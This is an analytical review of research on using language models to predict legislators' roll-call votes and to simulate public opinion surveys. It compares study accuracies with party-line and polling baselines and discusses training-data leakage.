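None of these methods works if the text doesn't describe what members are voting on. *Building an Archetype* (Chumacero, 2026) studies 4,609 votes in the convention that drafted a new constitution for Chile in 2021 and 2022. Chumacero points out that a vote on a numbered amendment may divide members sharply, but a method that reads only the words can't tell what the amendment would do.

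### What happens in a new Congress

The text models above were tested only within the Congress they were trained on. In *Party Matters*, Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2018) tested models on later Congresses. They trained the models on votes from 2005 to 2012, then predicted votes from 2013–14 and 2015–16, using only legislators who also appeared in the training data. All three worked at FiscalNote, which sells legislative data and analysis.

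Kornilova and colleagues also made the test harder by leaving out the roughly 42% of bills on which fewer than 1% of legislators voted no, such as those that name a post office. This lowered the score for always guessing yes to 68.3% in the training years. The method of Kraft and colleagues scored 81.1% on this data, compared with 90.6% in their own study. Removing the easy votes probably explains a good part of the gap, though the two studies also covered different years and used different input (Kornilova and colleagues used bill summaries).

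Their main addition was data on what percentage of a bill's sponsors were Republicans and what percentage were Democrats. The model keeps two versions of the text, one for each party, and gives each a weight that depends on that party's share of the sponsors. Two tax bills with similar wording can then get different predictions if Republicans sponsored one and Democrats sponsored the other.

| Accuracy in the study by Kornilova and colleagues | Within 2005–12 | 2013–14 | 2015–16 |
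|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess yes | 68.3% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Text only | 83.2% | 77.5% | 69.6% |
| Sponsors only | 80.9% | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Text and sponsors | 86.2% | 83.6% | 71.0% |

A simpler way of representing the text, again with sponsor data, did slightly better in 2015–16, at 71.9%, the best result for those years.

The model that used only the bills' text lost almost six points in 2013–14. Kornilova and colleagues suggest this happened because about three quarters of the bills that come up for a vote have a sponsor from the party in power. While Democrats are in control, a health bill that reaches a vote is probably Democratic, so a model can learn that Democrats support bills that mention health. Once Republicans take over, a bill with much the same vocabulary may be an attempt to undo the earlier one. Adding the sponsors corrects for this. In 2013–14, a model that used only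 the sponsors did better than the one that used only the text, and adding the text to the sponsors gained only 1.3 points.

Bills' sponsors predicted votes less well in 2015–16. A conservative group of House Republicans, the Freedom Caucus, had begun to defy the party's leaders, and the Speaker, John Boehner, was eventually forced out. The best model's accuracy fell from 83.6% in 2013–14 to 71.9%. This was partly because the votes were harder to predict, as guessing yes also became less accurate, but the model's lead over that guess still shrank from 17.7 points to 10.8. The model made 56% fewer errors than guessing yes in the training years, 52% fewer in 2013–14 and only 28% fewer in 2015–16. It could not have predicted the party's split from the eight years of votes it was trained on, and governments would most want a forecast at times like this.

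Using the full text of bills instead of summaries didn't help either. With full text and no sponsor data, accuracy in 2015–16 was 57.9%, lower than always guessing yes. The researchers had to cut long bills off at 2,000 words, so they didn't test how well a system that could read whole bills would predict votes.

It is unclear how much these text models add to a plain party-line guess. Kraft and colleagues and Kornilova and colleagues don't report a party-line baseline. Gerrish and Blei trained a separate baseline for each party, but memory limits forced them to restrict its vocabulary, and it did worse than always guessing yea. The sponsors-only model is the closest thing to a party-line guess made in advance, and the text improved on it by one to five points in the two later Congresses.

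### The bills that never reach a vote

Every result so far concerns bills that reached a vote, and most bills don't. Kornilova and colleagues report that close to 20,000 bills are introduced in each two-year Congress, but their data for 2013–14 contains votes on only 360, after they removed the near-unanimous ones. Party leaders strongly influence which bills reach a vote. Kraft and colleagues describe a theory among political scientists that the majority party allows a vote only on bills it can unite behind and pass. This process, called agenda selection, makes the voting record a biased sample of what politicians think about policies.

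Suppose a government considers 100 drafts. On 60 of them, 95% of its own legislators are in favour. The other 40 split the party, with only 55% in favour. The leaders bring only the 60 safe drafts to a vote. In the voting record, the governing party's legislators vote yes 95% of the time, although their average support across all 100 drafts was 79%. A model trained on this record would also predict about 95% support for a divisive draft, so it would be wrong by 40 points on the drafts that officials have most reason to worry about.

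Bills also change before a vote. Leaders may remove a clause or add money for a particular region until they have enough support, so the text that members vote on is often a compromise. A member's vote for that compromise doesn't show what they thought of the original.

One response is to predict separately whether a bill will reach the floor. Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle did this for the American states, whose legislators propose over 100,000 bills a year, using the text of more than a million bills. Forecasting whether a draft will pass requires both predictions, because a model of roll-call votes estimates only the chance that a bill passes once it reaches a vote. If a draft has a 10% chance of reaching a vote and a 90% chance of passing once it does, its overall chance of passing is 9%.

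When leaders drop a draft, the evidence of members' views on it is outside the roll calls, in speeches, interviews, letters and private conversations. A language model may have been trained on some of the public material, which is one reason to think a simulated legislator could reflect information that an ideal point doesn't capture.

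## Do language models predict legislators' votes any better?

In one simulation of the US House, a language model beat older methods by a wide margin when past votes were scarce. But no test so far has shown simulated legislators beating the party-line baseline. In the test that comes closest to this comparison, the best model made more mistakes than guessing from each party group's position. Most of the test votes also came from years that the models' training data may cover.

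### A simulated House of Representatives

*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2025) used a language model to play 432 members of the House. The prompt for each member begins with a profile that gives the member's party, committees, education and birthplace, some facts about the district such as median income, the bills the member has sponsored, and 20 of the member's past votes.

The model then considers the bill from three points of view that political scientists use to describe how representatives decide. A trustee does what they think is best for the country, a delegate does what most of their constituents want, and a follower does what the party's leaders want. The model weighs the three and chooses a vote. One test bill would have minted a coin for the 250th anniversary of the Marine Corps. Playing a Republican, the model cited the legislator's respect for the military, the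 many service families in his district and his leaders' support for the bill. It correctly predicted a yea, though hardly anyone opposes a bill like that.

The model first predicts the votes of the Speaker, the two party leaders, the chair of the committee behind the bill, and members of any caucus (a group of members with a shared cause) that works on the subject. The system then adds these predictions to the prompts for everyone else. The prompts never include the leaders' real votes on the bill, so a forecaster could run the system before the vote.

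Li and colleagues sorted votes from the 117th and 118th Congresses (2021 to 2025) by date, then used the earliest for training and the latest for testing. The Political Actor Agent needs no training of its own and uses only 20 past votes per member from the training portion, while the models it is compared with are trained on all of it. These include the ideal-point variant by Kraft and colleagues from the previous section and UPPAM, which is trained largely on social media data.

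| Accuracy, by share of votes used for training | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Actor Agent with GPT-4o-mini | 91.8% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| Political Actor Agent with Llama 3 70B | 85.9% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| UPPAM, the most accurate rival | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% |
| Ideal-point variant by Kraft and colleagues | 80.9% | 82.2% | 86.1% |

With the least training data, the GPT-4o-mini version led the ideal-point variant by 10.9 points and UPPAM by 5.3. With three times as much data, it led UPPAM by only 0.4 points. The Llama version trailed UPPAM throughout, so the result depends on the language model as well as the method.

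Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. Accuracy fell to 80.1% without the three points of view and to 80.7% without the leaders voting first. Removing any one of the personal details, the sponsored bills or the past votes from the profile lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. Removing the facts about the district lowered it by less than one point, even though the delegate view is supposed to be based on them. The system is therefore unlikely to be much help to an official who wants to know how a policy's local effects will change votes.

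### Prediction or memory?

OpenAI gives October 2023 as GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so the training data could cover every vote in the 117th Congress and most of the first year of the 118th. Li and colleagues don't discuss cutoffs or say how many of their test votes came after the cutoff. They also built the profiles from Wikipedia pages as of March 2024, which may describe members' actions after some of the test votes.

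They did check whether the model was recalling votes by name. When they replaced members' names and bill numbers with random numbers, accuracy fell by only one point, to 90.8%. When they swapped the names of members with opposing views, it fell to 90.1%. A model that recalled votes by name would have done much worse after the swap.

However, the model could still have learned about the bill in training. If its training data showed that Republicans opposed a well-known bill, it could predict nearly every vote from the party in the profile alone, even with the members' names changed. Testing it on votes held after its training cutoff would rule this out.

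Li and colleagues also don't report the most important comparison, a party-line baseline, or say whether they left out unanimous or nearly unanimous votes. Many of the votes may have been lopsided, because accuracy was still 78.6% when they removed the whole profile. A model that doesn't know a member's party can hardly do better than guess how most of the House will vote, so the majorities must often have been large, unless the prompt still included the member's name and the model inferred the party from it.

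Li and colleagues also report a macro-averaged F1 of 92.2 out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini. This measure averages the scores for yeas, nays and abstentions, weighting them equally. Even with perfect scores on yeas and nays, the model would have needed about 77 on abstentions to reach that average (3 × 92.2 − 200 = 76.6). That is hard to explain, because abstentions are rare and depend on tactics, and the European studies described below either failed to predict them or left them out. Li and colleagues don't publish a separate score for abstentions, so it's unclear whether the system predicted them well or whether the average means something else.

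In *Enhancing LLMs in Predictive Political QA with Semi-Structured Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the Political Actor Agent on another set of American roll-call votes and got much worse results, with macro-averaged F1 scores of 42 to 44. The task had only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would score 50 if yeas and nays were equally common, and about 45 if yeas were four times as common. Their result shows that the method can fail badly with a weaker model, but it doesn't refute the original result, because they used much smaller models, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and were promoting a competing method.

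The paper's own method scored between 44 and 56. It adds to the prompt a summary of the member's apparent stance on the subject and a numerical description of which other politicians the member tends to side with. With Meta's Llama model, removing the numerical description, which is the information the older ideal-point models use, lowered the score from 56 to 39.

### The European Parliament

Kreutner and colleagues gave a model each member's basic details and speeches from the debate instead of a voting record. Members had cast 27,770 votes on the 47 proposals in the test. About 77% of these votes were in favour, 17% were against and 6% were abstentions.

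The best model, Llama 3 70B, reached a weighted F1 of 0.793 when it wrote out its reasoning before voting and 0.772 when it didn't. Always guessing FOR would score 0.666. Llama hardly ever predicted an abstention. The Qwen models did so more often, but at best 13% of the abstentions they predicted were real, and they caught fewer than 10% of actual abstentions. Kreutner and colleagues point out that most abstentions come from groups that are usually in opposition, which can risk abstaining, while a group trying to hold a majority together can't. A simulated member has no majority or career to protect.

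The model usually got the group's position right for the Social Democrats, the liberals of Renew and the Greens, and most of its mistakes there concerned members who broke with their group. For the groups at the edges, the Left, the European Conservatives and Reformists, and the far-right Identity and Democracy, it often got the whole group's position wrong. Getting a group's position wrong matters more to someone counting votes, because it miscounts dozens of votes instead of one. Across all groups and proposals, the model got 86% of the group positions right.

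Kreutner and colleagues don't report how well a member's group predicts the member's vote, but Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) do in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*. Their dataset, EuroParlVote, links about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament to 969 votes over seven years. They left out abstentions and built a test set with 774 votes for and 774 against. Always guessing FOR would be right 88% of the time in their training data, which keeps the natural proportions, but only half the time in the test set. Scores on EuroParlVote therefore look lower than scores on ordinary votes and aren't comparable with the 91.8% from the US House.

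The best model, GPT-4o, correctly predicted 84.2% of 1,548 votes. Guessing that each member votes the way their group usually does was right 65.3% of the time, and guessing that they vote as most of their group did on that particular vote was right 88.3% of the time. The second method uses hindsight, and Yang and colleagues treat it as a practical upper limit. But most groups have made their positions public by the time members speak in a debate, which is when GPT-4o could make its predictions.

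The task in EuroParlVote is also easier than forecasting, because the prompt includes a speech by the member whose vote the model has to predict. The model mostly needs to work out whether the speaker sounds in favour. It still made mistakes when members were sarcastic, or when they criticised how slowly a measure was working but supported it.

Without the speech, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50.4%, about chance, and it answered FOR nearly every time. The only other information in the prompt was the debate's topic and the member's gender, so this is limited evidence of how well the model can predict votes without a speech. It would probably have done better with the member's name and party, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that without the speech.

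The two studies differ on which members are hard to predict. In EuroParlVote, GPT-4o got 86% of Identity and Democracy's votes right but only 66% of the Greens' votes, roughly the reverse of what Kreutner and colleagues found. One possible reason is that EuroParlVote gives the model the member's own words. Yang and colleagues suggest that far-right speeches are more uniform and direct, which would make them easier to classify. If so, a model can recognise a far-right member's position from a speech but is bad at inferring it from the member's party and the general debate.

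### What an official has before the debate

Both European tests give the model speeches from the debate, which do not exist yet when an official is testing a draft in private. By the time they do, the groups have chosen their positions, and the official can read those in the speeches without a simulation.

An experiment by Kreutner and colleagues suggests that the real speeches may not be necessary for predicting votes. They had Llama use only the information in the real speeches to write new ones arguing the opposite, then gave these to the simulated members. The weighted F1 fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. Predictions hardly changed for the centrist groups, but simulated members of the groups at the political edges voted against proposals much more often.

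So an official could perhaps have a model write arguments for and against a draft and use those to predict the vote. Nobody has tested this, and it may not work as well, because the reversed speeches still covered the points that real politicians had chosen to raise. A model that starts from the draft alone would have to guess which clause will cause trouble, and that is often what the official wants to find out.

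The Political Actor Agent needs only the bill and what is already known about the members, not speeches, so its design fits the official's situation best. But its accuracy is also the hardest to trust, because many of the votes it had to predict may have been in the model's training text.

### Where the model starts from

A model has its own voting tendencies, which show when it votes without a persona. When told only to be helpful assistants, the larger Llama and Qwen models in Kreutner and colleagues' study each supported 43 of the 47 proposals. Part of this support came from the debates, because about two thirds of the speeches were in favour. When the speeches argued the opposite, Llama supported 32 proposals, but Qwen's votes didn't change.

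In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale, using 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. They removed the persuasive introductions and had models vote on what each motion proposed. In all three countries, the models agreed most often with left-wing and green parties, and least with parties such as Geert Wilders's PVV, the Norwegian Progress Party and Vox. Two models with extra training for Norwegian and Spanish showed the same pattern.

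Chen and colleagues then added a party's name to the prompt, as if that party had proposed the motion, without changing the motion's text. GPT-4o mini became less likely to support motions credited to right-wing parties in all three countries, while some of the smaller models became more favourable to motions credited to almost any party.

Kornilova and colleagues found that a vote predictor improves a lot when it is given the party of a bill's sponsor. A language model needs this information too, but the party's name may also affect its vote for reasons unrelated to the member it is playing. Chen and colleagues did not give their models personas, so their study doesn't show how much of this effect remains when a model has one. The weak results for the groups at the edges of the European Parliament suggest that some of it does. Chen and colleagues also used only models that were small or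 dated from 2024 or earlier.

### Reputation and voting record

Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, compared language models with a simple party average. The task was to place 225 members of the Swiss National Council on a left-right scale, not to predict their votes. The researchers calculated the members' true positions from a sample of 1,000 votes in the 2015–2019 parliament. Placing every member at the national average gives an average error of 2.29 points, compared with 0.30 for placing each member at their party's average.

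GPT-5 was off by 0.75. The best version, which also had three worked examples and a database summary of the member's committees, party and canton, was off by 0.58, nearly twice the error of the party average. The party averages come from the true scores, so no forecaster could have had them in advance. But GPT-5 came out in 2025, years after these votes, and its training data may well have covered them. A forecaster could also use the party averages from the previous parliament.

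The model placed the Greens too far to the left and the Social Democrats too far to the right. Yuan and colleagues explain that the Greens have a reputation for being to the left of the Social Democrats, but in those years they often voted closer to the centre to build alliances. The model was also worse at telling individual Social Democrats apart than members of other parties.

Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, draws a distinction that may explain this, between measuring politicians' ideology from what they do, such as how they vote, and measuring it from how other people see them. Wu cites earlier studies in which language models placed US senators in an order close to NOMINATE's, but argues that such scores are closer to measuring how people see the senators. In the US Senate, reputations mostly match voting records, so the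 two kinds of measure give similar results. But when a party changes its tactics, as the Swiss Greens did, a model that relies on reputation would miss the change.

### Members who break with their party

A better method could improve on the party-line baseline by predicting rebel votes, which the baseline gets wrong by definition. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines the votes its system got wrong. The system uses small language models to turn a bill's text into numbers, which a conventional learning algorithm combines with facts such as a member's name, party and seniority. It doesn't simulate legislators. After training on earlier votes, it predicted 85% of later individual votes correctly in Israel and between 78% and 80% in Canada, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

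The system predicted votes well when members followed their party and badly when they didn't. In December 2023, two Canadian Conservatives, Philip Lawrence and Chris Warkentin, supported funding for museums and economic development that their party opposed, and the system predicted neither vote. It sometimes got whole parties wrong. It predicted that the Conservatives would oppose a bill to exempt farming from Canada's carbon tax and that the Liberals would support it, but the reverse happened. The system had apparently identified the bill's subject but not which way the bill would move policy. A simulated legislator may be better at this, since a large language model can interpret what a clause does. Mizrahi and colleagues compared their system only with other learning algorithms, not with a simple guess that members vote with their party.

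In Kreutner and colleagues' study, the simulated members of a group disagreed with one another almost as much as the real ones did. The median variance of votes within a group was 0.08 in the simulation and 0.10 in reality. (A variance of zero would mean that everyone in the group voted the same way.) But most of the errors for the centre-left groups concerned members who had broken with their group, so the model seems to have been much better at estimating how many members would rebel than at identifying which ones.

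### Newer models and newer votes

The newest models in these tests of real votes date from 2025. A short search found no study that tests a model released in 2026 on real roll-call votes, and none that published its predictions before the vote. Kreutner and colleagues come closest to predicting votes in advance, because all the votes in their study come after Llama 3's stated training cutoff. They note that they can't verify this date, and that the training text may include earlier votes on similar proposals.

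Two recent studies simulate legislators for purposes other than predicting votes. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates legislatures in seven countries with models that include Google's Gemma 4, from 2026. Its 100 bills are fictional, so there are no real votes to compare with. It also fixes in advance how much members care about their district and their party. Members who represent a district give 70% of the weight to the district and 30% to the party. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) builds simulated Swiss lawmakers from twenty years of records and tries them on twelve projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Each simulated lawmaker's instructions include the real member's vote, because the aim is to write a joint statement that reflects the range of views within a party.

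Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and the best current ones would probably score higher on all of these tests. But newer models usually have later training cutoffs, so their training text may include more of the votes used in the tests. The 2024 votes that were new to Llama 3, for example, are unlikely to be new to a model released in 2026. Only tests on votes held after a model's cutoff can show whether it scores higher because it predicts better or because its training text covered the votes.

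### New members and thin records

Li and colleagues argue that their method suits newly elected members, whose voting records are short, but their results support this only in part. In the test with 20% of the votes for training, each simulated member still had a profile with 20 past votes. Without those past votes, accuracy fell to 83.4%, below the 86.5% that UPPAM reached in the same test with the training votes available. A member who has just taken office also has no sponsored bills in Congress, and nobody has tested the system with neither past votes nor sponsored bills.

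So the method's advantage is clearest for members with a short voting record, for example in the first months of a new Congress. UPPAM and the other trained models need more votes to match it.

For a member with no record, the party provides most of the information. Kreutner and colleagues gave their smaller Llama model only a member's name, and it scored 0.681, barely more than always guessing FOR. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722. Adding the rest of the persona, including country, European group, age and gender, raised it only to 0.728. A forecaster who knows how the party will vote therefore gains little from the persona.

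Language models are more useful where no better method exists. Kreutner and colleagues mention earlier work in which conventional machine learning predicted votes in the European Parliament only slightly better than always guessing the majority's vote. In a country with many parties, little research on voting and no published ideal points, a simulated parliament may give a reasonable first guess, as long as officials don't rely on it to predict abstentions, rebel votes or the votes of parties far from the centre.

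A simulation also gives reasons for its predictions, which an ideal-point model doesn't, and Li and colleagues present this as one of the main benefits. But Kreutner and colleagues found that their models wrote convincing arguments, with correct details from the politician's life, for positions the politician had not taken. An official reading such an argument can't tell from the text whether the predicted vote is right.

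## How closely do simulated publics match real surveys?

Simulated publics are judged against real surveys, which have errors of their own that vary with how the pollster finds people. On a few questions that pollsters ask constantly, the best simulations match a poll about as closely as a second poll would. Over wider sets of questions, their average errors range from about 7 to 14 points, which is more than even cheap online polls usually make.

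### How far off real surveys are

Pew Research Center (2023) measures a survey's accuracy against benchmarks, which are figures from a more reliable source such as official election returns. Donald Trump won 47% of the vote in 2020, so a survey that puts him at 42% has an error of −5 points, and one that puts him at 49% has an error of +2. The errors partly cancel when averaged, giving −1.5 points, which makes both surveys look more accurate than they were. Mean absolute error ignores direction and gives 3.5 points.

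Some of a poll's error comes from chance. If half of a population supports a measure and a pollster picks 1,000 people at random, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 1.6 points, and the poll will miss by about 1.3 points on average. With 5,000 people, the average miss falls to 0.6 points. Most of the remaining error comes from who answers. Only 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, and those who do may think differently from those who don't.

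Online pollsters use either probability panels, whose members are recruited at random, for example from a list of addresses, or opt-in panels, whose members volunteer. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* reports a typical mean absolute error of 1 to 3 points for probability panels and 5 to 6 for opt-in panels. StatSocial sells simulated surveys that compete with both, so it has no reason to understate the panels' errors.

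Opt-in polls are also getting harder to trust. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warns that fake respondents, some of them AI-run bots, have become more sophisticated and distort estimates for Hispanic adults and young people in particular. Pew Research Center tested three remedies on a November 2024 survey, and each slightly increased the survey's overestimate of Democratic support (*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, 2026). Fake respondents had tended to say they voted for the winner, Trump, which hid part of the error. A simulation that closely matches an opt-in poll may therefore be reproducing the poll's errors.

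### Estimating small groups from real answers

A national poll of 1,000 people includes very few from any one town, or with any one combination of age, education and region. Pollsters handle this with multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. The final step is the same weighted sum used earlier for the simulated poll of three groups, but the support figures come from a statistical model fitted to real people's answers to the same question.

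The regression is "multilevel" because it pulls a group's figure towards the overall average, more strongly when fewer of its members answered. Suppose overall support is 50% and groups typically differ from that by about 10 points. The weight on a group's own answers is roughly n ÷ (n + 25), where n is the number of its members in the poll. The 25 is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer, 0.25, divided by the variance between groups, 0.01. If three out of four members polled are in favour, the raw figure is 75%, but the weight is 4 ÷ 29, or 0.14, so the estimate is about 53%. If 75 out of 100 are in favour, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 70%.

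A real MRP model does this for many characteristics at once. Its estimate for young renters in a small town uses survey responses from young people elsewhere, renters elsewhere and the town's other residents. The size of each group comes from census counts.

In a simulated public, a language model takes the place of the regression in multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). Morris and colleagues note that MRP also produces predictions, not measurements, so the two methods have more in common than vendors suggest when they talk of "respondents". But an MRP estimate depends on what some people said about the policy in question, while a simulated public can consist entirely of guesses.

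### Pew's experiment

For a Pew report, Smith and five colleagues tested digital twins by giving AI models profile information about survey participants and comparing the simulated answers with real ones from three rounds of the American Trends Panel, Pew's probability panel. On nearly 300 questions, the simulated answers were off by an average of 12 percentage points, as the local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Pew test finds AI survey stand-ins miss public opinion by 12 points* (2026). That is about twice the typical error of an opt-in panel. An error that size could turn 56% support for a policy into 44%.

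The average covers a mix of questions, including topical ones and some that tested factual knowledge. To match the public on the factual questions, a model must get them wrong about as often as people do.

The simulations made large errors for Republicans, one of the country's two largest political groups, although vendors and critics usually discuss subgroup errors as a problem of small or hard-to-reach groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal. Near-unanimous agreement in a simulated public is therefore a reason for officials to doubt the simulation.

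Pew holds that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion, so it isn't neutral about simulation. But it is a non-profit that sells neither polls nor simulations, which makes its result easier to trust than those of companies that sell them.

### Verasight's tests

The polling company Verasight has published a series of tests over more than a year, each designed to fix problems in the one before. In the first and simplest, the researchers described each of 1,500 real respondents in a paragraph and asked GPT-4o-mini how that person would answer three questions. On approval of Trump, the simulated total was about four points off, but the model predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of him approved. On a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes, it put the wrong side ahead.

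Errors on Trump's approval and on which party people would vote for in Congress ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, according to a passage of the report quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The same passage gives an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic subgroups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, which looks back at the first test, instead gives 10 points on average and up to 30 for the smallest subgroups.

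In the second test, the researchers tried adding voters' turnout records and their views on Trump's tariffs, using step-by-step reasoning, and switching to a newer model, GPT-5. The prediction of the congressional vote improved, but the prediction of Trump's approval got worse, and predictions on immigration stayed badly wrong with every change.

The third test covered mostly nonpolitical subjects such as health care, education and technology, with only one political topic out of six. Researchers used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 people's answers to 52 questions, and the mean absolute error was 14.5 percentage points. That is worse than it sounds because each question had about six possible answers. Each misplaced answer makes one option too high and another too low, so the share of misplaced answers is the average error times the number of options, divided by two, or about 43%.

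### A stronger simulation

In June 2026, Morris and colleagues built a system called THESEUS to give the method its best chance. They drew 1,000 simulated adults from US census records, so each had a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location. Because census records don't include political views, the researchers trained multilevel regressions on about 15,000 real Verasight interviews to predict each simulated person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, main source of news and view of their own finances. GPT-5.4 then received each profile and gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions.

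The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied sevenfold between questions. The last column of the table applies the same conversion as before.

| Question | Answer options | Mean absolute error | Misplaced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Approval of Trump | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
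| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Choice between tax cuts and social spending | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Awareness of the US strike on Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

To see how much of this was due to chance, the researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 people from their real survey data and measured how far each sample's results were from the full survey's. THESEUS did almost as well as these samples on the first two questions, but much worse on most of the others.

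Increasing the simulated sample from 500 to 5,000 people reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as GPT-5.4, and combining a GPT model with a Claude model made almost no difference. Making the model reason through each person's profile before answering helped most, reducing the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

Two features of the test make THESEUS look somewhat better than it might in ordinary use. Verasight calculated the "real" answers from the same pool of 15,000 interviews that supplied the simulated people's politics, so the 6.6 points measure the distance from Verasight's own surveys and don't include any error in them. The researchers also put their knowledge of how polls usually turn out into the prompt. For example, it told the model to expect 2% to 5% of people to say "don't know" about a president but 18% to 35% on unfamiliar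 policies. Someone with less polling experience might not have known what numbers to use.

### A vendor's 3.3 points

StatSocial reports a mean absolute error of 3.3 points when it compares its digital twins with studies by organisations including Pew, Gallup, Nielsen, the Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve. It says the twins draw on the behaviour, interests and demographics of more than 150 million American adults. StatSocial advertises the accuracy of a probability panel at the speed of a synthetic one, but its error is slightly above the 1 to 3 points it gives for probability panels.

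Its figure and Verasight's could both be correct. THESEUS had an average error of 3.4 points on its five best questions and 10.4 points on its five worst, so a company could get from one number to the other by choosing different questions, without better technology. Models also tend to train on published studies by well-known organisations, so leakage could affect a comparison with those studies unless the results came out after the model's training cutoff.

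The order of facts in a prompt can also change the results. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) gave a model the same facts about each respondent in the same words but in a different order, and the totals sometimes moved by ten points or more. Someone can therefore make a simulation look good or bad by trying several orders and publishing only one result.

StatSocial sells simulations and Verasight sells interviews with real people, so each firm has a commercial interest in the result. Enns, Goranson and colleagues have also used an accuracy test to promote Verasight's panel, calling its accuracy "even more impressive" because its sample was smaller than those in the Pew study they compared it with. Still, Verasight's findings deserve more weight than its commercial interest would suggest, because it published the prompt, the wording and the error for every question in the THESEUS test and reported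 the two questions on which the rival method did nearly as well as its own. Pew, which has nothing to sell, found an even larger average error than THESEUS had.

### What the 85% figure means

Supporters of simulated publics often cite the 85% figure from the 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues, who built simulated twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. *AI-generated survey data* lists this result as a normalised accuracy of 0.85 with GPT-4o, and notes that the interviews gave no advantage in predicting behaviour in economic games, where participants typically have to divide or risk money.

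The 85% is a ratio, and the twins did not get 85% of answers right. People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency over two weeks:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats

If someone gives the same answer to 80 of 100 questions when asked again, and the twin matches 68 of the 100 answers, the normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. Dividing is reasonable because a twin can hardly be expected to predict a person better than that person's own earlier answers do. However, it makes a modest result look impressive unless the reader knows what a trivial method would score.

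After the same division, the November 2026 results given earlier become about 0.75 for giving everyone the most common answer, about 0.76 for demographic personas and about 0.92 for the best twins. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 0.75 to 1. The best twins cover about two thirds of that distance, and a score of 0.85 would cover about two fifths.

Later work, such as the Dutch twins of Jia and colleagues, suggests that rich information about each person helps. It doesn't guarantee accurate totals, since Pew's twins also had profiles and their totals were still off by 12 points. THESEUS had only five predicted attitudes per person, and Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 of its 6.6 points of error to predicting those attitudes. That split is rough, since errors from the two steps don't simply add up, but it suggests that knowing real people's views matters at least as much as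 the language model.

The interview study used two-hour interviews with each of 1,052 people, more than 2,000 hours in total, so its success is not evidence about how well a product that starts from demographics would work.

### Which questions a simulated public gets right

Simulated publics do best on familiar questions that divide people by party. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in Trump's approval and in the congressional vote, so a model given those three facts about a person has nearly all the information needed to predict their answers. These simulations add little for policymakers, because pollsters already publish these numbers regularly.

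Simulations do much worse on new questions, where they would be most useful. The question with the largest error in the THESEUS test was about a US military strike on Venezuela that took place after the model's training cutoff. Adding recent news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the simulated people converged on the national picture in the news summary and stopped differing from one another. Moving the answers halfway towards the model's separate estimate of national opinion helped more, especially for recent events, but the result is then part simulated poll and part forecast of the national total.

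MRP also can't help with a new question until someone has asked real people about it, but asking them may not cost much. Morris and colleagues put the cost of the 15,000 interviews behind THESEUS at $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4,500 per 1,000 interviews. Even if a short survey costs more per person, a government can usually afford one for any policy that affects many people. A poll with the 5-to-6-point error typical of opt-in panels would still be more accurate than a simulation that is off by 11 or 13 points.

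There is less evidence on local opinion. The closest test is Verasight's forecast of the 2026 Senate elections, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicted the votes of 1,000 personas in each of 14 states. Verasight drew the personas from a table of 21 million population groups, matched to the 2024 results. This is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) with a language model in place of the regression. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election.

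The simulation did slightly worse than polling averages from the same day, calling 9 of the 14 winners while the polls called 10. Its typical error in the margin between two candidates was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polls. These correspond to errors of about 4 and 3 points in each candidate's share of the vote, because an error in the margin is roughly twice the error in either share. Both leaned too Republican, the simulation by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) also found that polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The difference in accuracy between the simulation and the polls could be partly chance, because there were only 14 races and the errors ran in the same direction.

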